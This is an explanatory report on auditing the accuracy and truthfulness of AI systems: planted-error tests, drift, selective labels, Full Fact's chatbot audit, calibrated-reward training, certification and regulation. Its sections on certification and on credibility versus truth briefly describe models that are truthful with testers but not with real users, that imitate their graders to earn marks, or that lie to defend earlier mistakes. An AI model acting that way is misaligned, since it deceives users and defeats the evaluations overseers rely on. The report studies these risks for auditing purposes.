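An organisation that relies on staff to catch a model's mistakes can test whether they do by planting errors. An auditor takes cases with known answers, puts wrong advice into a random selection of them, and mixes all the cases into ordinary work. The auditor also needs to record how often staff reject comparable correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

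Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 70% with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. If the model makes 60 similar errors a month in 2,000 letters, about 18 would get past the reviewers. Results for one person are much less certain. A reviewer who catches four of five planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

The estimate applies to real work only if the planted errors resemble the model's own. Crude mistakes that the model would never make are too easy to catch, so the auditor should base the planted errors on ones found in past output. Spitzer and colleagues planted no errors and left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. That is more realistic, but GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning gave them only four wrong diagnoses in 20 cases to study.

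A high error rate in a study may also make people more suspicious of the advice than they would be at work. In the trials with AI-trained doctors, half the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Planting one error in every 50 cases is closer to normal use of a good model, but a study then needs 5,000 cases to include 100 errors.

Planting errors means deceiving the people being tested. Von Felten and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, explained it afterwards and gave participants another chance to withdraw their consent. In a workplace, managers can warn staff that there will be tests without saying when. This is fairer, but it may make staff more careful than usual and so raise the catch rate.

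Tests with planted errors also need to protect patients and customers. The trials with doctors used written cases, so a missed error could not hurt anyone. A hospital could do the same by planting errors only in invented or closed cases. If it tested drafts about current patients, someone who knew where the errors were would have to stop each one before it affected treatment. That is hard to guarantee in urgent care, so hospitals should not plant errors there.

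The test can also change the behaviour it measures. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which trust collapsed after people saw a system make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. Staff who discover planted errors may start to reject good advice. The auditor should therefore tell them afterwards which errors were planted and how often the model is wrong in normal use, then measure both ratios again.

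## Monitoring accuracy after a system is in use

A system can pass every test before release and still become less accurate afterwards, a change known as drift. One cause is a change in what people ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 98% of common questions right and 80% of rare ones. If 10% of questions are rare, it is right 96.2% of the time. If a specialist clinic starts using it and the share of rare questions rises to 40%, its accuracy falls to 90.8%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

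Facts change, so a correct answer about a benefit becomes false when the government changes the rate. Developers update models, and the new version may make different mistakes. People's habits also change. Staff who read every draft for patients in the first month may approve drafts unread after a year with few errors. More of the model's mistakes will then reach patients, even if it makes no more than before.

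To find the cause of a drop in accuracy, an auditor can ask the model the same questions every week, keeping the answer key up to date, and separately grade a random sample of its answers to users. If accuracy falls on both, probably either the model has changed or its answers are out of date. If it falls only on the answers to users, users are probably asking different questions. If the answers are as good as before but the final decisions are worse, the auditor should look at how people use the answers.

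### When nobody sees the outcome

Marking a system's answers on real cases requires knowing the right answers, and the decision made in a case can prevent anyone from learning them. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A hospital that clears a scan doesn't order the biopsy that might have shown a cancer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome (a "label"). In this made-up example, the lender never sees how the second row divides.

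| | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Refused | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The lender sees that 95% of its approvals were right. But it refused 300 people who would have repaid, so only 670 of its 1,000 decisions, or 67%, were right. From the approved loans alone, it can tell only that its accuracy is between 57% (if everyone it refused would have repaid) and 97% (if they would all have defaulted).

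D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But applicants whom the officer refused and the system would have approved got no loan, so they had no repayment record. If such applicants make up 10% of the total, they alone could make the system's error rate up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than the officers'. The system's own confidence can't show which is more accurate, because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines on cases without outcomes.

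Missing outcomes can even hide a model that ranks people in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from a heart trace (ECG) which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They trained the models only on patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, the researchers compared the models' scores with serious heart events in the next 30 days, and the AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478. The two outcomes differ, so the drop isn't an exact measure of lost accuracy, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

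The likely reason is that doctors also consider symptoms and blood tests, which the models did not have. Imagine 1,000 patients with normal traces, 50 of whom have a disease that the trace can't show. Doctors test 45 of those 50 because of their symptoms, and 45 of the other 950. Half of the tested patients have the disease, compared with five of the 910 untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients would learn to treat a normal trace as a sign of disease. Schubert and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, had an AUROC of 0.310 among untested patients, while their models trained on three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709.

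### Recovering the missing outcomes

**Random second reviews** are the most dependable remedy. The lender could approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random. Each of the 40 represents ten refused applicants, so if ten default, the lender estimates that 100 of the 400 would have defaulted. Its estimated overall accuracy is then 67%, with a margin of about five points. The lender loses money on the ten bad loans. A hospital can have another radiologist read a random sample of cleared scans, which takes only reading time, although the second reader may miss the same cancer.

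Follow-up can find errors that both readers missed. The MASAI trial did this by counting cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a clear screen. But by the time such results arrive, the clinic may be using a newer version of the software. A quicker measure, such as heart events within 30 days, is less exact because a missed illness doesn't always cause an event and some events have other causes.

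**Weighting** uses only the known outcomes. If a lender approved half of its self-employed applicants, each approved one counts twice, to also represent one who was refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions. Among applicants with the same recorded details, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if officers also relied on something they didn't record, such as an applicant's manner in the interview. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that analysts can't adjust for information they don't have.

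Schubert and colleagues tested this in a simulation. The ranking stayed reversed when they weighted by the model's input alone, but was corrected when they weighted by everything that had influenced testing. Random second reviews avoid this problem because the auditor sets, and so knows, each case's chance of selection.

Differences between staff can also reveal some outcomes. If a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, the loans made by a lenient officer show what would have happened to some of the people a strict officer refuses. They don't show what would have happened to applicants whom every officer refuses. In medicine, treating a patient may make it impossible to learn whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for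 such patients and evaluates them separately from patients whose outcomes are certain. Other evaluations should also separate the two groups, because a single combined score would treat guesses as equal to known outcomes.

A randomised trial can compare two ways of deciding on applications even if the refused applicants' outcomes remain unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved this, and D'Amour explains the proof. To run such a trial, a lender could randomly assign 1,000 applicants to officers working alone and another 1,000 to officers with AI.

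| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Officers with AI | 650 | 622 | 28 |

Because the lender formed the groups at random, each contains about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with AI approved 52 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused about 52 fewer. They also approved two fewer people who defaulted, which makes about 54 fewer errors. The trial shows the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total in either. This estimate also assumes that who or what recommended a loan doesn't affect whether the person repays it.

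### Records written by someone who saw the advice

Sometimes the model has influenced the recorded outcome. If a doctor reads the model's suggestion before recording a diagnosis, an auditor who scores the model against that diagnosis is partly comparing the model with itself.

The 1,000-case audit and imaginary hospitals B and C show how large the distortion can be. The model was right in 82.5% of cases at all three. The table shows how accurate it appears when the auditor treats the final decision as the truth, assuming each case has only two possible answers.

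| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| The audit | 82.5% | 86% |
| Hospital B, which accepted nearly all advice | 82.5% | 98% |
| Hospital C, which rejected much good advice | 82.5% | 78% |

The model appears most accurate at the hospital where staff check it least. If staff at any of these hospitals became less careful over the years, the records would make the model appear to improve. If a developer retrained the model on hospital B's records, it would also learn to repeat its own mistakes.

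*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls biases in labels, such as recorded diagnoses, "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone and suggests that detecting them may take a planned experiment. The simplest experiment is a blind review, in which an expert judges a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the model's output or the recorded diagnosis. Laboratory results are also harder to influence with the model's advice than diagnoses are, although the advice may have affected which patients were tested.

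*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends documenting who decided on the labels and how they were generated, and marking any labels at high risk of bias. For a hybrid system, each record should also include whether the person had seen the model's advice and which version of the model produced it. Unless someone notes this at the time, auditors can't later identify and set aside the records where the person had seen the advice.

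### How many cases to check

The number of cases depends on the smallest change the auditor needs to notice. If the error rate was *p*₀ and the auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to *p*₁, the sample should be about

*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of noticing a real rise. For a rise from 5% to 8%, *n* is about 480. At a 5% error rate, the auditor would expect 24 errors in 480 cases, and should investigate if there are 34 or more. For a rise from 5% to 6%, *n* is about 3,900.

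The formula treats the original 5% error rate as known. If that rate also comes from a sample, the auditor needs about 1,060 cases before and another 1,060 after to detect the same rise to 8%. Repeated checks can also cause false alarms. With 480 cases a month and an unchanged error rate, about 3% of months will have 34 or more errors by chance, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly 30%. After a first alarm, the auditor should therefore check a second sample, and conclude that accuracy has fallen only if the result repeats. When errors could cause serious harm, staff should take precautions while they wait for the second result.

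When errors are very rare, a random sample that contains none can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 random cases contain no errors, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If they contain one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Auditors often want to check a larger share of risky cases. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month, 1,000 of them about drug doses, and the auditor checks 240 of those and 240 of the rest.

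| | All answers | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 1,000 | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |

Adding up the errors gives 30 of 480, or 6.25%, which is too high because dose questions are half of the sample but only a tenth of the answers. The correct estimate weights each rate by its share of all answers:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2.5% = 3.25%

The margin on this overall rate is 1.8 points, slightly wider than the 1.6 points from 480 answers drawn at random from the whole month. But the margin on the dose answers is only about 4 points. It would be more than 8 with a fully random sample, which would contain only about 48 of them. The auditor must still check some of every kind of answer, because weighting can't correct for a kind that nobody checked. If a model marks the answers, the auditor also has to correct for its mistakes.

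### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested public chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report that is the first in a series planned over a year. Every day for ten weeks, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, not a model, marked the answers on five criteria. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the five chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and dates the start to mid-July.

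| Criterion | What an answer should do |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Make accurate claims and represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Express uncertainty, cite good sources and separate fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Use current information and recognise when knowledge may be out of date |
| Consistency | Stay materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes |
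| Civic responsibility | Be balanced on democratic questions and avoid amplifying misinformation |

Only the first of these is close to narrow truthfulness. The others cover consistency and much of what Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. The chatbots did worse when facts had changed. According to TRT Haber, DeepSeek named Sir Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave asylum seekers' weekly payment as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year earlier.

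Other answers varied from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. One model stopped giving a coherent answer to one question. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer on 30% of days, a test on a single day has a 70% chance of missing the problem. A week of daily tests would miss it about 8% of the time, if each day's answer is independent of the others.

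Gemini made a subtler mistake on 4 August, when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210, which still included the arrivals on 1 August. Several models also gave a single rule for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, and cited sources inconsistently. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, objected that right, outdated and wrong answers all came in the same confident tone. OpenAI replied that improving factual accuracy was a main focus and that its newer models were reducing errors.

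The design is good at detecting changes over time, but 22 questions can't give an error rate for everything people ask. Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot but cover only 22 topics. A chatbot that gave the same outdated payment amount every day would have a 4.5% error rate from one missing fact. Dated examples like those above can't rank the five chatbots either. The questions are also about British life. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on current news, found a performance gap in Hindi and heavy reliance on English-language sources for news in other languages. A service with users in several languages therefore needs a sample from each language.

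Other repeated audits produce much worse figures because they choose harder questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news and reports that they repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI with more than 3,100 questions, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI could cover so many questions because its own AI model marked the answers, but its figure therefore also depends on that model's accuracy. Each audit is more useful for tracking changes on its own questions than for comparison with the others.

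Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, which lets others check the marking. Because the answers are public, later reports will also need some unpublished questions.

### Who should check, and what access they need

The organisation that uses a system is best placed to do the weekly checks, because it has the records and can act at once. It also has reasons to prefer a good result, so someone outside it should draw some of the samples and mark them again. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that most people now accept the need for outside auditors of AI companies' systems. He added that these auditors can't be embedded in the companies.

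Full Fact's daily test needs little more than the access any user has. Other questions require much more.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the model answers set questions correctly | Ordinary user access and the version behind each answer |
| How often it is wrong in real use | All the stored answers, from which to draw a random sample |
| Whether people use its advice well | First judgements, advice and final decisions |
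| How many refusals or clearances are wrong | Authority to order second reviews, and follow-up records |
| Why accuracy has changed | Dates of changes to the model, its instructions and its sources |

The auditor should draw the sample. If the company chooses 480 conversations itself, the auditor can mark every one correctly and still learn nothing reliable about the rest. Conversations may contain medical or financial details, so the auditor may have to read them on the company's premises or with names removed. But removing too much information can make marking impossible. Without the patient's weight, for example, the auditor couldn't tell that 4,000 mg of paracetamol was a dangerous answer for a woman who weighed 34 kg.

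Independent auditors make mistakes, so the companies they criticise need a way to challenge them. Anthropic responded to the Forum AI study by asking to review the underlying data. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish its results in full, which would let companies dispute individual verdicts. An auditor of private records can't publish them, but can have a second auditor mark the same sample and then publish how often the two agree. The company should be able to correct factual errors before the audit is published, but not to block publication. Unless a contract or the law guarantees these terms, the company can end the audit by withdrawing access.

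## Turning a measure into a requirement

A developer can use a measure of truthfulness as a reward in training. A certifier can require a certain score before a system goes on sale, and an adjudicator can apply the measure to a single statement that someone has complained about. Evans and colleagues discuss all three uses, which need different information and miss different falsehoods.

| | What it needs | What it can miss |
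|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Answers that a program or grader can mark quickly | Falsehoods that the grader accepts |
| Certification | Full access to the system before release | Behaviour that appears only with real users |
| Adjudication | A record of the statement and its context | Falsehoods that nobody notices |

### Training with a calibrated reward

A model that is rewarded only for right answers learns to guess. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by putting a random confidence threshold in each training prompt and rewarding the model by the rule of Kalai and colleagues. This didn't work, because the model declined to answer about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It declined some questions even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

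Their second method takes the threshold out of the prompt.

1. The model receives a maths problem and writes a solution, a final answer and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1.
2. A program checks the answer and sets *v* to 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates the reward, 2*pv* − *p*².
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

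The reward is an average over every threshold a user might choose. Suppose software shows the answer only if *p* is at least the threshold *t*. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a withheld one earns 2*t* − 1, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above *t*. The software shows the answer at thresholds from 0 to *p* and withholds it from *p* to 1. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

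*p*(2*v* − 1) + (*p* − *p*²) = 2*pv* − *p*²

The model earns 0.99 for a right answer given at 90% confidence and loses 0.81 for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence *p* equals *q*, and that maximum is *q*². The model therefore gains by reporting its real chance of being right and by raising that chance.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems.

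| | Accuracy if it always answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.599 |
| After training with a right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.518 |
| After training with the calibrated reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.208 |

With so few problems, the 3.4-point gain in accuracy over ordinary training could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that calibration improved without reducing accuracy. GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its confidence was worse at predicting which of its answers were right.

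The drawback is that the model withholds some answers. The published tables don't give the share of problems on which it showed an answer, but they do put bounds on it. At a threshold of 50%, the calibrated model either showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78.2% of problems. It therefore withheld right answers on at most 21.8%, and showed answers on between 18% and 61%.

Wu and colleagues trained the model only on maths but also tested it on SimpleQA. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%, while its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704 and its Brier score fell from 0.762 to 0.341. They conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over to new subjects. The model got better at ranking its answers, but the confidence it stated was still far too high. Stating 6% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.055, much better than the model's 0.341.

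A reward for the whole answer can leave the confidence in individual steps badly calibrated. If the overall confidence is the product of the step confidences, a model can state 80% for each of ten steps in a wrong solution and still report only 11% overall. Using the lowest step confidence instead encourages the model to assign low confidence to its weakest step. With that change, the AUROC for individual claims rose from 0.617 before training to 0.788, with GPT-5 judging the claims.

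All of this training used problems whose answers a program can check. For medical or historical claims, the reward would have to come from an answer key or a grader, and the model would learn their mistakes too.

### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

Zong and colleagues change the prompt without changing the model's weights. In their I-CALM prompt, they tell the model that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", though they never actually award the points. They also ask the model for its confidence and list principles such as telling the truth. The table converts their published rates for GPT-5 mini into answers per 1,000 PopQA questions.

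| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 453 | 517 | 30 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 |
| I-CALM prompt | 364 | 200 | 436 |

Compared with the question alone, I-CALM removed 317 wrong answers and lost 89 right ones. The simpler instruction scored higher under I-CALM's own point system, 446 to 338. But that instruction is unreliable across models, since it made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of questions. With I-CALM, the model still answered 45%.

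The model's choices about when to answer also didn't fit the payoffs. Under them, it should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right, but 64.5% of its answers were right. In a related test, Zong and colleagues made the announced penalty for a wrong answer 100 times larger. This should have made the model answer only when it was nearly certain to be right, but the share of wrong answers was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% under the original penalty. Raising the payoff for abstaining to 40 cut the share to 28.5%.

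Prompting takes little effort and works on models whose weights are private, so it is a sensible first step for a company that uses someone else's model. But it is a weak basis for a certificate, because whoever deploys the model next can delete the prompt.

### Certification and adjudication

To be 95% confident that a system states fewer than one negligent falsehood per 1,000 answers, a certifier would need to check about 3,000 random answers and find no such falsehoods. Marking that many by hand is expensive, so Evans and colleagues expect certifiers to automate part of the work. They warn that a system might then be truthful with automated testers but not with people. As a further check, they suggest searching a system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent.

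Averages can hide rare but serious falsehoods, so a certifier can also search for the worst ones. No current type of system is likely to meet a requirement that it never state a falsehood. Evans and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that a system never lie to defend an earlier mistake. A certifier could test this by finding false answers, asking follow-up questions about each, and failing a system that sticks to its answer despite clear evidence.

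A company could submit one model for certification and deploy another. Evans and colleagues knew of no general way for users to verify what software a remote computer is running without trusting some part of that computer. As a fallback, they propose auditing companies occasionally and revoking the certificates of any that cheat. Since developers update models often, the certificate should also state which version it covers.

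The adjudicator starts with a recorded statement and first establishes what it meant. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues would weight each meaning by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. If 80% of listeners think of height and the rest think of volume, the statement scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The adjudicator then determines whether the statement was false and whether AI systems at the time could have recognised that.

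Fully investigating every complaint would take too long. Cheap software could handle most of them, with expert panels or juries deciding the uncertain cases, as long as someone regularly tests whether the software predicts the panels' verdicts. Certification and adjudication work best together, because real complaints reveal failures that the certifier's questions missed. Outside testers can help by getting systems on sale to produce falsehoods and publishing the results, much as consumer groups test products.

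### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must declare their accuracy level and the metrics used. The article sets no minimum score, and a provider could declare a low overall error rate even if the system misses many of the cases it is meant to detect.

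The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. Providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Neither duty applies yet. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* says that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, an annotated copy of *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

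European data protection law already requires accuracy, but only for information about identifiable people. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data, and Article 16 gives people a right to have it corrected. Both articles apply whether or not anyone intended to deceive, so they are closer to a truthfulness rule than to an honesty rule. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb cited the accuracy principle in a complaint to Norway's regulator, after ChatGPT falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. Such an error is difficult to correct because a model has no single entry for the man that a developer could edit. A developer can block answers about him, but this hides the false statement without removing what produces it.

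Courts have reached different results on liability, partly because the facts and legal claims differed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding.

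The Georgia court also found no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The test for negligent falsehoods could help provide such evidence. If nearly every comparable system gave the right answer or declined to answer, a claimant would have evidence that the error was avoidable.

### Whether a standard rewards truth or only credibility

Examiners can reward only what they believe to be true. A developer who trains a system to pass their tests is therefore training it to be credible, which may not make it truthful where the examiners are wrong or can't check. Friedl and colleagues' proofs support this worry by showing that a system that imitates its examiner can earn full marks in training. The problem is worse when almost everyone believes a falsehood, including the examiners, because a system that states the truth will then fail.

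A standard can also shift deception to forms it doesn't cover. Suppose a rule stops the hat seller from claiming that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light. The seller could switch to "Dermatologists recommend wearing a hat in strong sun", which is true but leaves many customers with the same false belief. If a certificate also made customers more trusting, they could end up worse off than before. Evans and colleagues accept that greater trust could make the remaining falsehoods more harmful, and recommend extra checks before high-stakes decisions.

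Hidden tests are a partial defence because they stop a developer from training on the exact questions. One way to look for such training is to compare public and private scores, as was done on AA-Omniscience. But hidden questions are as prone to the examiners' mistakes as public ones, so hiding them does not protect against errors the two sets share.

Changing the grader makes it harder for a model to exploit one grader's weaknesses. In the FACTS Grounding check, one judge wrongly passed about half of the ungrounded responses and the other about a third. If their mistakes were unrelated, both judges would wrongly pass only about 17% of these responses. Graders with similar training probably share some mistakes, so the real figure is likely higher. Researchers could test this directly by training one model against a single grader and another against a changing panel, then having people check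 both models' responses for falsehoods.

The best defence is to score statements against outcomes that the examiners don't control. A delivery forecast is right if the parcel arrives on the stated day, whatever an examiner thought beforehand. Evans and colleagues suggest prediction markets as one source of such judgements. This defence is slow and works only for claims that events eventually settle. It also fails if the system's advice affects which outcomes anyone sees. For example, if a lender refuses a loan on the system's advice, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

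Penalties that grow with severity address a different problem, in which many small errors outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest a penalty of

(1 − accuracy)^*a*

where a higher *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* = 1, ten half-truths that each score 0.5 cost 5 points and one complete falsehood costs 1. With *a* = 4, the half-truths together cost about 0.6, less than the falsehood. This is a proposal without experimental support, and it measures how false a claim is, not how much harm it does. Overstating a country's population tenfold may mislead nobody, while a small error in a drug dose can kill. Where examiners can estimate harm, they should include it in the penalty.

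After these defences, the objection is still strongest for claims that nobody can check independently, and much weaker for those that can be checked, such as a maximum drug dose or a delivery date. Regulators should therefore start with checkable claims, and a certificate should list the subjects it covers instead of calling the whole system truthful.

### Who controls the examiners

Whoever appoints the examiners gains some control over what AI systems may state. Evans and colleagues compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but they also describe a more gradual route. A government appoints sympathetic examiners, their verdicts become precedents, and developers train later systems to match them, so the bias could remain after that government has left power.

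Examiners with no political motive can also hold back a true claim. Evans and colleagues give the example of a public health agency that, in mid-2020, wants an AI system to tell people that COVID-19 is airborne. The evidence was harder to verify then, so a strict standard might have discouraged the agency from giving useful advice.

Their main safeguard is to let a system dispute a verdict as long as it discloses that it is doing so, and they would treat a ban on such open disagreement as a warning sign. They also want examiners to hear evidence from the system's owner, publish their reasons in at least some cases, and reverse the penalty if a penalized statement turns out to be true. The rules should apply only to AI systems, so that people remain free to challenge the verdicts.

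Splitting the power among several bodies also helps, but only if a ban requires enough of them to agree. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10% chance of political capture, independent of the others. There is a 41% chance that at least one is captured, but only a 0.9% chance that three or more are. Five bodies are therefore more dangerous than one if any of them can ban a statement alone, but much safer if a ban needs three votes. However, a determined government could pressure all five at once, so independence requires separate funding and appointments.

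Evans and colleagues also consider letting private regulators compete to enforce government standards. Competition might keep costs down, but a regulator that depends on companies for business has a reason to be lenient. Evans and colleagues call for small experiments before any broad rule, which is sensible because most of these safeguards have no track record with AI systems.

### Whether a required human check makes decisions accurate

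Because AI can be unreliable, many rules require a person to check its output. This improves accuracy only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. For example, reviewers reading 10,000 letters drafted by a model might catch 60% of the false ones and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones.

| Model's error rate | Errors with no check | Caught | Introduced | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
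| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |

The same reviewers reduce errors in the weaker model's letters but more than double them in the better model's. Review breaks even at a model error rate of 0.02/(0.60 + 0.02), or about 3.2%. In practice, reviewers may become less careful as errors become rarer, which would raise the break-even point.

In experiments, the clinicians reading spinal X-rays were more accurate than their model, while the dermatology doctors were less accurate than theirs. Article 14 asks providers to support awareness of automation bias, but awareness is not enough, since wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training.

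A human check can serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. *Article 14* gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is broader than accuracy.

A rule meant to improve accuracy should require evidence that the check works. The organisation could plant errors, count how many the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they make wrong, and repeat the test after each major update. It may find that reviewers should check fewer outputs. Suppose 60 of the better model's 100 errors are among the 1,000 letters in which it has the least confidence. If reviewers read only those letters, they would catch 36 errors and introduce about 19, leaving 83 errors, compared with 100 if nobody checked and 238 if reviewers read everything.
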